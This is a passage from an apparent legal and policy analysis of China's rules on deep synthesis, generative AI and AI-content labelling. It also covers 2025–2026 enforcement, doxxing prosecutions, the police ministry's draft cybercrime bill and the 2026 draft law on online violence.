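The CAC, the industry ministry and the police ministry issued *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), the Deep Synthesis Provisions, in November 2022. The provisions cover technology that uses deep learning, virtual reality and similar methods to produce text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes. This includes face swapping and voice cloning, as well as chatbots, music generators and software that repairs old photographs.

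Most of the duties fall on the provider, the organisation or person that offers the service. Some also fall on "technical supporters", who supply the underlying technology. A person who makes a picture with the service is a "user". Article 6 forbids anyone from using deep synthesis for activities that laws or State Council regulations prohibit, including infringing other people's rights.

#### Identity checks and logs

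Article 9 requires providers to verify users' identities by mobile phone number, identity card number, company registration code or the national online identity service. Providers may not let unverified users publish anything.

Article 10 requires providers to use software or human reviewers to check both what users put in and what the service produces. Providers must build a database of features to recognise illegal and harmful content and keep the relevant logs. When they find such content, they must deal with it, save the records and report it to the authorities. They can warn the user responsible, or restrict, suspend or close the account.

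Together, these duties should mean that anyone who makes a fake sexual image with a compliant Chinese app leaves a verified identity and a record. This addresses the problem faced by Zheng Linghua, who could not find the people behind the accounts. However, the logs identify only the person who used the tool, so if that person passes the image to others, they do not show who spread it.

#### The consent of the person in the picture

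Article 14 applies to services that can edit faces, voices and other biometric information. The provider must prompt users to tell the person whose biometric information they are editing and to get that person's separate consent. Separate consent means agreement to this specific use, not a general agreement to terms and conditions.

Article 14 requires the provider only to give the prompt, not to check that the person has agreed, and somebody making an image to humiliate a former partner will not ask. The prompt may still be useful afterwards, because a user who clicked past it can hardly claim not to have known that consent was needed.

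#### Labels and corrections

The Deep Synthesis Provisions require two kinds of mark. Article 16 requires providers to mark everything their services generate or edit, in a way that does not interfere with its use. Article 17 requires them to add a conspicuous label as well when the result could confuse or mislead the public. It lists face generation and replacement, imitated voices, text that imitates a human writer, realistic virtual scenes and other services that significantly change content. For anything outside that list, providers must offer a labelling function and tell users about it. Article 18 forbids anyone to remove, alter or hide the marks by technical means.

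Under Article 11, providers must have a system for correcting rumours. When a provider discovers that someone has used deep synthesis to make or spread false information, it must take prompt steps to refute the information, keep records and report to the authorities. Article 11 does not specify what a correction should look like or give the person depicted any say in it. A public correction of a fabricated news story is probably welcome, but the victim of a fake intimate video might prefer that the provider delete it quietly, since a correction could lead more people to look for it.

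#### What the final text left out

The CAC's draft of January 2022 was tougher in several respects. Its explanatory note, included with Creemers' translation (*Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)*), mentioned people using the technology to smear others and impersonate them for fraud. The draft expressly prohibited content that harmed someone's reputation, likeness or privacy. It would also have made providers stop distributing unlabelled content until they had labelled it, with fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious violations. The draft also confirmed that violators who harmed others would bear civil liability.

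The final text omits all of these passages. Other rules partly make up for this, because a victim can still sue under the Civil Code, and the algorithm rules already require platforms to label synthetic content before distributing it further. But the Deep Synthesis Provisions set no fine of their own. Under Article 22, officials apply existing laws and State Council regulations, with heavier punishment within those laws when the consequences are serious.

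Providers may worry more about Article 21. If officials find that a service poses a large information security risk, they can require it to suspend updates, new registrations or other functions until it has fixed the problem. A week without new users could easily cost a popular app more than 100,000 yuan.

### The Generative AI Measures

In July 2023, the CAC and six other departments issued *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), the Generative AI Measures. The Measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China, including services that other companies access through a programming interface. A company or university that develops a model without offering it to the public there is exempt. Under Article 20, the CAC notifies the relevant bodies to take technical measures against foreign services that break the rules, which probably means blocking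 them.

Article 4 restores some of the protections cut from the deep synthesis draft. People who provide or use generative AI must respect others' lawful rights and may not harm anyone's physical or mental health or infringe their rights to likeness, reputation, honour, privacy or personal information. Because the article applies to users as well as providers, a person who generates a defamatory image breaks it even before posting the image.

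Article 9 gives providers the responsibilities of a producer of online content, so a provider would struggle to blame only the user who typed the prompt. Article 12 requires providers to label images, videos and other generated content in line with the Deep Synthesis Provisions.

Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating and transmitting it, remove it and report it. The provider must also correct the underlying problem, for example by retraining the model. This matters for abuse because the same prompt would otherwise produce another picture. If the provider finds that a user is breaking the law with the service, it must warn the user, restrict functions, or suspend or end access. It must also save the records and report the user.

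These duties begin when the provider discovers a problem, which can happen through a complaint. Article 15 requires the provider to have an accessible complaints channel and to publish its procedure and a time limit for replies, which it chooses itself. The provider must handle complaints from the public promptly and report the outcome, so a victim does not need an account with the service.

Article 18 gives only "users" a right to complain to the authorities about a service. The Measures define users as those who generate content with the service, and do not mention the people who appear in that content. The closest thing to a remedy for those people is Article 11, which requires providers to deal with individuals' requests to see, correct or delete their personal information. Someone whose photograph a stranger had uploaded to an image generator could probably use this to make the provider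 delete its copy, but that would not remove copies from social media.

Article 21 bases penalties on four existing laws, including the Cybersecurity Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. Where none of them covers a violation, officials can issue a warning or a notice of criticism and order a correction. If the provider refuses, or the case is serious, they can suspend the service. The April 2023 draft had included fines and the termination of services. According to PwC China's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023), the drafters removed these to balance regulation with technological development, preferring to first guide companies to correct their mistakes.

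Unlike the 2023 Guiding Opinions, which followed two months later and concern the attacker's punishment, the AI rules stayed focused on providers.

### Visible and embedded labels

The earlier rules required labels but did not specify what a label should look like or how a platform could recognise content made with another company's tool. The CAC and three other departments filled this gap in March 2025 with *人工智能生成合成内容标识办法* (2025), the Labelling Measures. A mandatory national standard with a nearly identical Chinese title, *人工智能生成合成内容标识方法* (2025), sets out the technical details. Both took effect on 1 September 2025.

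China's labelling standard, GB 45438-2025, is mandatory, as the prefix "GB" indicates. Recommended standards have the prefix "GB/T". Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* describes mandatory standards as having almost the same authority as laws and regulations.

#### What the AI service adds

The service that generates the content first adds a visible label, in the situations where the Deep Synthesis Provisions require one because the public might be misled. A written label must contain "AI" or its Chinese equivalent, together with a word for "generated" or "synthesised". The standard then has different requirements for each medium:

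- **Text:** the label goes at the beginning, at the end or somewhere suitable in the middle. A small corner mark reading "AI" is also enough.
- **Images:** the label goes along an edge or in a corner. Its characters must be at least 5% as tall as the image's shortest side, so a picture 1,080 pixels wide and 1,920 high needs characters at least 54 pixels tall.
- **Audio:** the service adds a spoken notice or a rhythm of short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI".
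- **Video:** the label appears on the opening frames for at least two seconds, with the same minimum height as on an image.

If the service lets users download or export the content, the file must also contain the visible label.

Next, the service embeds a second label in the file's metadata, which is descriptive information stored in the file and not normally visible. The standard requires a field with "AIGC" (AI-generated content) in its name. This field records whether the content is AI-generated, which service produced it and the unique number the service gave it. It also has space for the distributing platform's name and that platform's own number for the content. Two reserved fields can hold security information, such as a digital signature to help reveal tampering.

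The standard permits invisible watermarks in the picture or sound itself but does not require them. In questions and answers published with the Labelling Measures, the CAC said that watermarks in media files and hidden labels in text were still technically difficult or might raise companies' costs. Leaving watermarks optional makes the system cheap to run but heavily dependent on metadata.

Under Article 9 of the Measures, a user can ask a service for a copy without the visible label, though the embedded label stays in the file. The service may agree if its terms make the user responsible for labelling the content. It must record who received the copy and keep that record for at least six months.

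#### How a platform sorts an upload

When someone uploads a file, the platform looks for the embedded label. What it does next depends on what it finds there, what the uploader declares and what the platform can detect for itself. Article 6 of the Labelling Measures sets out the categories, and the standard gives each a value to record in the metadata:

| What the platform finds | What it tells viewers | Value in the metadata |
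|---|---|---|
| Metadata that identifies the content as AI-generated | The content is AI-generated | 1 (confirmed) |
| No embedded label, but the uploader declares that AI generated it | The content may be AI-generated | 2 (possible) |
| No embedded label and no declaration, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI | The content is suspected to be AI-generated | 3 (suspected) |
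| None of these | Nothing | None |

An uploader's declaration that content is AI-generated leads only to a "possible" label. Uploaders often know best, but they can be wrong, and some might declare a genuine photograph to be AI-generated to discredit it. Article 10 forbids people to harm others' rights through improper labelling, which seems to cover such false declarations.

In the first three cases, the platform must also write its own name and a content number into the metadata. If the file later reaches another platform, that platform can read the result of the earlier check.

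#### A file that has lost its metadata

If someone uses a compliant Chinese service to generate a fake photograph of a colleague, the original file has a visible label, and its metadata contains the value 1, the name of the service and the photograph's number. If the metadata is gone by the time someone uploads the file, the platform cannot confirm that the photograph is AI-generated. It has to ask the uploader, who has a strong reason not to admit it, and then rely on its own detection.

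If the platform finds a visible label or other traces, it adds new metadata and shows viewers a weaker warning, marking the photograph as suspected AI content. If it finds nothing, the photograph appears without any notice. Neither the Labelling Measures nor the standard sets a minimum accuracy for detection, so a platform that misses the photograph has not necessarily broken a rule.

The new metadata also cannot restore the old number. The police could have used that number to identify the service that made the photograph and, through the service's logs, a verified user. Without it, they would have to start with the account that posted the photograph.

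Metadata can disappear without bad intent. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a user study of AI labels, discusses C2PA, an industry standard for recording a file's origin. C2PA metadata does not survive a screenshot, and a platform that does not support the standard may strip it. The Chinese labels are also metadata and share this general weakness. A victim who saves only a screenshot as evidence may therefore lose the information that would identify the AI tool used.

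#### Duties on users and penalties

Article 10 requires people who post AI-generated content to declare it and use the platform's labelling function. It also forbids anyone to maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label, or to provide others with tools or services for doing so. Under Article 7, app stores must ask developers whether an app generates content with AI and, if it does, check its labelling materials.

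The Labelling Measures set no penalties of their own because the CAC classes them as a normative document, which ranks below a departmental rule. Under Article 13, officials instead apply existing laws, regulations and departmental rules. For example, a platform that knowingly distributes unlabelled content could face the fine in the algorithm rules, and an AI service that fails to label its output could face the penalties in the Generative AI Measures.

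### How well labelling works

China's labelling rules are unusually thorough on paper, but the evidence from practice is more mixed. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* compares the rules with the transparency duties in the EU's AI Act and the voluntary C2PA commitments of American companies. It finds that China's go further in several respects, because they are mandatory, have a measurable technical standard and make someone liable at every stage from the model developer to the user.

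#### Enforcement in 2026

In February 2026, the CAC announced that platforms had removed more than 13,000 accounts and 543,000 pieces of content over missing AI labels. *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin* (Li, 2026) described this as the first major enforcement action disclosed since the labels became mandatory. A headline from 香港中通社, a Hong Kong news agency, puts the number of accounts at 13,421 and describes the target as false information without AI labels, so at least some of these users had probably posted false information as well as omitting a label.

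Platforms tightened their own rules at about the same time. Xiaohongshu (RedNote in English) announced that it would label undeclared AI content that its systems detected and limit how widely it spread, according to TMTPost's *RedNote to Restrict Distribution of Unmarked AI-Generated Content* (2026). The limit on distribution goes beyond the Labelling Measures, which require only a notice. It may help victims more than a label does, because fewer people see the post.

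In April the CAC found labelling failures in three ByteDance products: the video editor Jianying, the virtual-character app Catbox and the image and video generator Jimeng. Jiang reported in *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* (2026) that regulators summoned the operators. The measures included inquiries, correction orders, warnings and penalties for the individuals responsible, according to Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026). GMT8 Press reported in *The Cyberspace Administration has lawfully dealt with websites and platforms* (2026) that the CAC cited the Cybersecurity Law, the Generative AI Measures and the Labelling Measures.

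These well-resourced products from one of China's largest technology companies were still failing almost eight months after the labels became mandatory. Smaller services may well have done worse.

The number of accounts removed for unlabelled AI-generated content kept growing, passing 98,000 by early May, according to a machine-written summary, OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026). That month, Lexology's *China makes AI labelling a compliance priority for online platforms* (2026) reported that the regulator had expanded enforcement to short-video labels and was paying more attention to how companies handle metadata.

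A wider campaign against the misuse of AI also began in April. In its first phase, officials acted against more than 14,000 AI products, 26,000 accounts and 6 million pieces of content, according to 香港中通社's *中國網信辦整治AI應用亂象 已查處賬號4.9萬餘個* (2026). By early September, the second phase had added 5.61 million pieces of content, 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps. That phase targeted AI-made falsehoods, violent or vulgar content, impersonation and harm to children, so its totals are a poor measure of action on labels alone.

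The campaign dealt with some conduct that resembles online violence. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported penalties for accounts that used swapped faces and voices to impersonate public figures. Large platforms also expanded the databases they use to recognise manipulated faces and cloned voices. By October, labelling requirements were among the main reasons for tougher AI enforcement in China, according to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026).

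#### Tests of compliance

Enforcement totals show that regulators were active, but they don't measure the share of AI content that carries a label, because nobody knows how much unlabelled material the platforms missed. A rising total could mean better detection, more violations or more AI content.

Tests are more informative, though there are few of them for Chinese platforms. 尹 (2026) reported in *几块钱抹掉AI生成图水印绕过平台！去AI标识工具藏风险* that when a Southern Metropolis Daily reporter uploaded AI-generated images to several platforms, all of them labelled the untouched files within ten minutes but none labelled altered copies. The test was small, but it suggests that labelling works well when people don't try to avoid it. People who fabricate images to hurt someone are more likely to try.

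Studies outside China have used larger samples, under weaker legal duties. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) examined AI content on TikTok and found that 58% of it had no label in the first round of data collection and 41% in the second. Uploaders had added almost all the labels. The study found only one added by TikTok, although the company had reported labelling over 4 million AI-generated videos in a year. Labels that depend this much on uploaders are of little use against abusers, who can leave them off.

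Indicator, an online publication, tested how well toolmakers and platforms work together to label synthetic content. Its reporter made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI, and posted them on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. All five platforms had promised to label such content, but they did so inconsistently. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best. China's single mandatory metadata format should make this cooperation easier, because every platform has to look for the same field.

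Correctly labelling a humiliating video as AI-generated may not do much to stop it from spreading. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* found no statistically significant difference in engagement between labelled and unlabelled AI content on TikTok. This does not prove that labels have no effect, since the two groups of posts may have differed in other ways.

### What a victim could do with these rules

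On 30 August 2025, two days before the labels became mandatory, the billiards player Wang Sinuo issued a statement denouncing pornographic videos that appeared to show her. She said the videos were AI-generated and that she was taking legal action, according to Zhang in *China enforces AI labeling rules as deepfakes proliferate*.

A label would have reduced some of the harm in a case like this, because viewers would have known the videos were fake, and employers or relatives might have been less likely to believe them. But a fake sexual video can humiliate someone even when everybody knows it is fake. As *That's another doom I haven't thought about* points out, an AI label can show how an image was made but not why someone made it.

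Labelling also does not lead to removal. Pornography is illegal in China, so a platform must take down a pornographic video whether or not it has a label. The law is less clear on a fabricated picture of someone drunk, crying or in an embarrassing costume. If the picture is correctly labelled, the victim has to show that it is defamatory, insulting or otherwise unlawful, much as with an edited photograph before generative AI existed.

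The AI rules give a victim more places to complain, because both the company that made the tool and the platform that distributes the image must accept complaints from the public. If the victim knows which tool the attacker used, they can complain to the company that made it, which can then stop the attacker from making more images with it. Often the victim will not know, especially if the image's metadata is missing.

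Identifying the attacker is easier for the authorities than for the victim. Providers must keep logs, verify users and report illegal activity to regulators, but none of the four documents gives the person depicted a right to see this information. The victim has to persuade the police or a court to obtain it. Some records may be deleted before then, because a service that supplies a copy without a visible label has to keep its record of the recipient for only six months.

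Attackers can also avoid these records by running a model on their own computer, where no provider verifies their identity, reviews the prompt or embeds a label. They must still declare AI content when they upload the result, but compliance depends on their honesty. Anyone can download capable models, which limits what rules aimed at service providers can achieve.

The four documents give victims no right to compensation, an apology or an urgent court order. Fines go to the state, and a company can satisfy the regulator by correcting its systems without doing anything for the victim. Victims who wanted damages still had to sue under the Civil Code.

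## 2025 to mid-2026: AI-made abuse and the related bills

Between April 2024 and July 2026, when the draft law appeared, Chinese courts ruled on faked faces and voices, and prosecutors charged people who ran doxxing groups with thousands of members. The police ministry also published its own cybercrime bill, with provisions on online violence and AI.

### Faked faces and voices in court

The clearest court decisions on AI imitation come from civil suits by people whose faces or voices are publicly known. In April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court decided China's first case about an AI-generated voice. According to Newsgd, it held that recreating someone's identifiable voice without consent can infringe their rights. In a ruling reported in March 2026, the same court found for an actress whose face two companies had used in a short drama. An AI tool had put her likeness on one of the characters,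 and viewers believed she had taken part. *Beijing Internet Court sides with actress in AI dispute* (Cao, 2026) reported that the companies had to apologise publicly on their video platforms and compensate her.

Between those two rulings, on 10 September 2025, the court published eight "typical cases" on AI. Such cases guide other judges but are not binding precedents, according to China IP Law Update's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence*. The eight cases cover much more than abuse. The first in the court's collection, *涉人工智能典型案例* (2025), concerns copyright in a picture a man made with an image generator.

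The actress had two advantages over most targets of online violence: she knew whom to sue, and the companies had a business to protect. In August 2025, the billiards player Wang Sinuo announced legal action over pornographic AI videos. She faced a harder task if the people who made them were anonymous.

The Supreme People's Court addressed sexual fakes directly in guidelines on liability for AI-generated content, issued after the World AI Conference of July 2026. CADE's *China's Supreme People's Court issues AI-generated content guidelines* summarises them. Nobody may create or distribute a recognisable digital replica of another person without consent. A user who deliberately prompts a system to produce harmful infringing content can be liable, as can an AI company that receives notice of such content and fails to act in time. Courts may grant an injunction where waiting would cause serious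 and irreversible harm, which could include cases where an altered face is used to spread false sexual claims about someone.

That statement is more useful to victims than the 2023 Guiding Opinions, which only repeated the Civil Code's conditions for an injunction, but the judge still decides whether to grant one.

### The missing numbers

Nobody has published a national count of AI-made abuse, and there is no reliable figure for online violence in general. The Supreme People's Procuratorate's work report, *最高人民检察院工作报告* (2026), says prosecutors charged 182,000 people in 2025 with crimes committed through the internet. The same sentence mentions online violence, but the figure covers all internet crimes, so it cannot be used to measure abuse.

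Prosecutors charged 6,142 people in 2025 with crimes involving personal information. The figure for 2024 was 2,458, according to China Daily's *Crackdown on cyberbullying gears up* (2025). The two reports may have counted different things, so the figures don't establish that prosecutions more than doubled. The 2024 figure seems too low for a full count of the offence, given prosecutors' earlier total of more than 36,000 people in under five years.

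At a press conference on 8 January 2026, the police listed online violence among the problems they had targeted in 2025, according to 央视新闻. They reported that criminal cases of all kinds had fallen by 12.8% but gave no figure for online violence. The CAC publishes large totals for its AI campaigns, but these combine the abuse of individuals with vulgar videos, false news and other misuse.

According to the Supreme People's Court's work report, *最高人民法院工作报告* (2026), courts issued 435 personality-rights injunctions in 2025 against parents who had snatched or hidden their own children, 90.8% more than the year before. So courts are willing to use the Civil Code's "sleeping article" when the case is urgent and the respondent is known. Online abuse is often just as urgent, but the victim may know the respondent only by an account name.

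The same report describes a case in which a Henan court ordered a livestreamer to pay 2.6 million yuan for persistently defaming a well-known company and its owner. In another case it describes, a generative AI service made an error, but the developer was not liable because it had taken due care and the claimant had suffered no actual harm. The courts closed 960,000 personality-rights cases in the Civil Code's first five years, but the report does not give separate figures for online disputes or cases involving AI.

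### Doxxing as a business

Doxxing is better documented, because prosecutors could count stolen data and group members. The newer Chinese word for it is 开盒 ("opening the box"). Doxxers often start with a 社工库, a searchable database of leaked or stolen personal records.

Beijing prosecutors charged five people in October 2025 in the largest of these cases. According to Huanqiu's report on a press conference by the top prosecutor's office, one defendant, Lin, had illegally obtained more than 600 million sets of personal data, and another had more than 300 million. They sold data for cryptocurrency. Lin and two others also set up a website with 170 million sets, which drew more than 100,000 visits and supplied people's details over 1,300 times.

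The abuse took place in groups on foreign encrypted messaging services. Lin helped run one with more than 2,000 members, where administrators posted private details and insults. Another defendant passed the material on to groups with over 100,000 members in total. The charges were infringing personal information and illegally using information networks, two of the offences that the 2023 Guiding Opinions apply to online violence.

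In a smaller Beijing case, prosecutors in Haidian district charged two people who had set up a group of more than 30,000 members on a foreign platform and published over 3,000 sets of personal data there. One victim, whom 央视新闻 called Xiaoyu in an April 2025 report, performs in a virtual idol group and appears online only as an animated character. Strangers published her identity card number, home address, phone number and photographs. They flooded her phone with calls and texts, and for a time she relied on antidepressants.

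Xiaoyu could also see her details on the Chinese platforms Tieba and Weibo. Chinese regulators have little power over a group on a foreign encrypted service, but they can require a domestic platform to remove material that members copy from the group.

#### The Hangzhou public-interest suit

On 11 April 2025, prosecutors in Hangzhou filed a civil suit against six people who had doxxed internet celebrities and people in the news. Prosecutors had first noticed the case in April 2024. The six people's posts had drawn more than 4 million views. They advertised their channels, charged for personal details, and urged followers to make harassing phone calls to the people they exposed, according to Huanqiu.

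The six had made little provable profit, so damages based on it would have been trivial. Prosecutors consulted academics, a consumer association and the local internet regulator, then asked for 100,000 yuan. They considered the amount and type of data, the social harm, the cost of repairing it, the criminal fines and what the defendants could afford. The court granted the sum and ordered an apology in national media, as Huanqiu reported in September 2025.

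This money compensates for harm to the public interest, so it does not replace a victim's own claim. Split among six people, it comes to less than 17,000 yuan each. The apology may have been more painful than the payment for people who had used pseudonyms.

Some of the defendants' guardians were also defendants. Minors often take part in doxxing, but children under 16 bear no criminal responsibility for the offences that usually apply, so the law relies instead on their guardians or on corrective education.

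On 18 September 2025, the police ministry's cybercrime bureau published ten examples of online crime, including the doxxing of a prosecutor.

### The amended Cybersecurity Law and two sets of AI rules

The NPCSC amended the Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025. The most notable changes concern state support for AI, both as a cybersecurity tool and as a technology that itself needs to be secure, according to CSET's translation, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*. These additions give deepfake victims no specific provision to rely on. The law's general duties and penalties matter more to online abuse, and the CAC cited them against ByteDance's apps in April 2026.

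Two sets of CAC rules deal with AI that looks or behaves like a person. The first covers AI companions and similar services. The CAC published a draft on 27 December 2025 and took comments until 25 January 2026. On 10 April, the CAC and four other bodies, including the police ministry, issued the final version as interim measures. These took effect on 15 July, two weeks before the draft law appeared. The dates come from a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa (2026).

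The final text applies to services that imitate a human personality and offer *continuing* emotional interaction, a condition absent from the draft. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists content requirements, safety assessments, measures against addiction and extra protection for minors and elderly users. The rules mainly address the danger of a machine manipulating the person talking to it, which Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026) call "human-like inducement" in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*. This differs from a crowd attacking someone, although both can do psychological harm.

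The second set, on digital humans, is more closely related to face-swapping. The CAC published the draft on 3 April 2026. *Draft rules to regulate digital human services* (Li, 2026) explains that the draft defines digital humans as virtual figures that simulate human appearance. Either software or a live performer can control them, according to an analysis for retailers by the lawyer Huang Chunlin (黄春林). The definition therefore covers an AI copy of an actress and probably also the character that Xiaoyu plays.

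The draft measures, which were open for comment until 6 May, would require a service to get separate consent before processing the relevant personal data, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China opened consultation on draft Administrative Measures*. This looks stricter than the 2022 Deep Synthesis Provisions, which only require a provider to prompt its users to obtain consent. The requirement would help someone whose face a company had copied, but it would have done little for Xiaoyu, whose attackers exposed the real woman behind the character.

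### The police ministry's cybercrime bill

On 31 January 2026 the Ministry of Public Security published a draft Law on Preventing and Controlling Cybercrime, *网络犯罪防治法（征求意见稿）*, with 68 articles. The comment period ended on 2 March, according to CMS's *China releases draft law on preventing cybercrime for public comment* (2026). Most of the bill concerns fraud, gambling, money laundering and the trade in phone cards, bank accounts and software that supports them, but parts of it could also be used against online violence.

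#### Bulk accounts and stolen data

Article 12 would ban registering accounts in bulk with tools that evade a platform's checks, and holding large numbers of other people's accounts without good reason. Article 28 would ban using such accounts to post or to produce fake comments, reposts and likes. These bans would apply to the outside marketing firms that the CAC's algorithm rules do not cover.

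Article 14 would prohibit devices and software that automatically call a number until its owner cannot use it, or that force text messages onto strangers' phones. Attackers may have used such a tool against Xiaoyu. Article 22 would forbid illegally collecting, supplying or publishing personal information.

The penalties are heavy for conduct that falls short of a crime. Someone who publishes stolen personal data or runs fake accounts could be fined up to ten times their illegal income, or up to 500,000 yuan if they earned little or nothing. By comparison, the maximum fine that Liu Yanhong criticised in 2023 was 500 yuan. In serious cases, the police could also detain the person for up to 15 days.

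#### AI-generated rumours and unlabelled content

Three articles apply to AI:

- **Article 40** would make AI generation services detect and block the use of their tools to create or spread rumours and other illegal information, or to insult and defame people.
- **Article 41** would make online information services and makers of smart mobile devices look for AI-generated content. If it had no label, they would have to remove it or add one.
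- **Article 42** would make AI companies detect and stop illegal use of their services, keep records and report it to the police and other authorities.

Much of this repeats duties in the CAC's Generative AI Measures and Labelling Measures, but the bill would add its own fines. Under Article 60, a company that neglected these duties could face fines of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, or up to 5 million yuan in serious cases. The authorities could also close its website or app and fine the managers responsible up to 200,000 yuan each.

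Device makers are a new target. Phone companies do not normally inspect what their customers look at, and Article 41 does not specify whether they would have to check files stored on a phone, content in their own apps or everything on the screen. The broader readings would be very intrusive.

Article 41 also sets no standard of accuracy. Detection tools make mistakes, and a platform that feared a fine of 5 million yuan might delete a genuine video because it looked artificial. That would further harm a victim who had posted the video as evidence of abuse.

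#### Protection orders and police warnings

The bill's most direct help for victims is in two short articles. Under Article 48, police, internet regulators and other authorities at provincial level or above could issue a "network protection order" for a victim of online violence. Platforms would have to comply with the order and stop the abuse from spreading. Under Article 49, police at city level or above could send an attacker a written warning to stop.

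A protection order could be faster than a court injunction because no judge would need to approve it. But the bill does not specify how a victim would apply, what they would have to prove, how quickly the authorities would have to respond or how anyone could challenge the order. It also gives the power to issue orders to provincial-level authorities, although most victims would first ask for help at a local police station.

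Under the bill, a platform that ignored a protection order could be fined up to 5 million yuan, but an adult who ignored a police warning would face no specific penalty. The abuse itself might still be punishable under other laws. The bill does not define online violence.

Article 50 would protect minors from online threats, insults, defamation and malicious damage to their image. Offenders could face a fine of up to 200,000 yuan or, in serious cases, up to 500,000 yuan or ten times their illegal income, with detention of up to 15 days.

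### The case against the bill, and the ministry's reasons

In *China: Cybercrime Bill Entrenches Censorship, Surveillance*, Human Rights Watch called on the government to scrap the bill. It accepted that fraud, child sexual abuse material and illicit payments are legitimate concerns for the police, and that many of the restrictions already exist in Chinese law. It mainly objected that offences such as "disrupting online order" and spreading false information are so vague that officials could use them to punish lawful speech.

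The wording of Article 28 supports this complaint. It forbids disrupting online order by publishing false information, without requiring that the person knew it was false. The Guiding Opinions protect people who report misconduct in good faith. A victim who named the wrong attacker in good faith could therefore avoid a defamation charge but still be fined or detained under the bill.

Human Rights Watch also objected to tighter identity checks. Companies would have to verify users again when an account behaved abnormally, and more often in places and periods with high crime. This would make it easier to identify anonymous attackers, as many victims want, but also anonymous critics of the government. Other objections concern the duty to monitor users and report AI-generated "rumours", compulsory help with decryption, blacklists with no clear way off them, and bans on leaving China for up to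 three years after a criminal sentence. The organisation argued that the bill violates international protections for privacy and expression.

*New PRC Cybercrime Law Heralds Digital Iron Curtain* (Nie, 2026) focuses on the police's power to punish. Administrative detention needs neither a prosecutor's approval nor a court appearance, so officers could detain someone for two weeks on their own decision. Nie also expects companies to censor more than the law requires for fear of fines. This is plausible, since a platform loses very little by deleting one user's post.

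The ministry argued in an explanation attached to the bill that online crime depends on a chain of suppliers who provide accounts, software, customers and payment services. It said that punishing individual offenders afterwards cannot stop such crime, and that officials often lack a clear legal basis for acting against the suppliers. The ministry therefore wanted earlier, administrative supervision, with duties that vary with a company's size and technical ability. It had consulted other departments, researchers and experts from internet companies.

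The Lin case fits this argument well because one website could supply the material for attacks on thousands of people. But the explanation came out with the bill, before the criticism, and it does not address vague offences or the lack of independent checks. It also does not mention online violence or AI, so the ministry gives no reason there for the protection orders or the duty on phone makers.

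### Where the police and the CAC would overlap

Article 4 of the bill would put the police in charge of preventing cybercrime and require other departments, including the CAC, to cooperate closely with them. Under the draft law on online violence, the CAC would coordinate and the police would handle crimes. Each body has written a bill that gives itself the leading role. Nie notes that in China the ministry responsible for a subject usually drafts the law on it, but agrees with critics that this tends to expand police power.

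| | Cybercrime bill | Draft law on online violence |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 31 January 2026 | 29 July 2026 |
| Leading body | The police | The CAC |
| Main subject | Online crime and the trades that supply it | Concentrated or sustained attacks on people and organisations |
| Urgent order for a victim | Protection order from provincial-level authorities | Personality-rights injunction from a court |
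| Highest fine for a platform | 5 million yuan | 10 million yuan |

Suppose someone uses a Chinese app to make a sexual video of a teacher, and hundreds of accounts spread it with her address. Under the cybercrime bill, the police could pursue the owner of the accounts and the seller of her data, and demand records from the AI company. Under the draft law, the CAC could act against the platform for letting the attack grow. Both texts would cover the platform's failure to remove the video. The Administrative Penalty Law would prevent the police and the CAC from both fining the platform for the same act, but they could still send it different instructions.

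Two possible routes could be better for the teacher than one, provided that someone takes responsibility. Caixin reported that the draft law would also give victims new ways to seek police intervention, so she would probably deal with the police under either text. But Article 48 of the cybercrime bill lets both the police and internet regulators issue a protection order and requires neither to do so, so the rivalry and buck-passing that Liu had feared could still occur.

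The draft law on online violence may pass before the older cybercrime bill. The NPCSC listed the older bill as a backup project in its annual plans every year from 2021 to 2025, and the State Council had not submitted it by mid-February 2026, according to NPC Observer's *Cybercrime Prevention and Control Law of the People's Republic of China*. Nie expected it to pass by late 2027. The draft law on online violence is in the NPCSC's 2026 plan, so legislators may have to settle how the CAC and the police divide the work before they take up the police ministry's version.

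## July 2026: what the draft counts as online violence

The definition of online violence largely determines how far the CAC's new powers would extend, because most duties and penalties in the draft law depend on it. Article 2 defines online violence, Article 3 sets the draft's geographical reach, and Article 4 bans the conduct. 央视新闻 presented the definition as the first time China had marked the legal boundaries of online violence. That is true of online violence as conduct, although the 2024 Provisions had already defined "online violence information".

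### The parts of the definition

Under Article 2, online violence takes place through the internet and targets individuals or organisations. It must be "concentrated or sustained", and it must infringe reputation, honour, privacy, likeness, personal information or other lawful rights. It must also take one of four forms:

- concentrated posting of content such as insults, defamatory rumours, incitement of hatred, stirring up antagonism, threats, discrimination or prejudice
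- unlawful and concentrated publication of someone's personal information
- sustained online intimidation, harassment or similar conduct
- other online violence that infringes lawful rights

"Concentrated" (集中) suggests many posts about one target at about the same time. One person with fifty accounts could probably meet this test alone, because the word describes the posting rather than the number of people who post. "Sustained" (持续) suggests conduct that continues over a longer period, even without a sudden flood of posts.

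Article 2 does not specify a number of posts, participants or days, although Zhi Zhenfeng, the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences researcher, told 央视新闻 that the draft tries to introduce a quantitative standard. More precise standards may come later, since Article 23 would have the CAC and other departments classify online violence by its type, number of participants, reach and degree of harm.

The catch-all is circular, because it defines online violence partly as "other online violence". The general conditions still apply, so officials could not properly use the catch-all against a single post or against speech that infringes nobody's rights. It could cover attacks that don't fit the other forms, perhaps including hundreds of false complaints meant to get someone's account closed.

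### What changed from the 2024 Provisions

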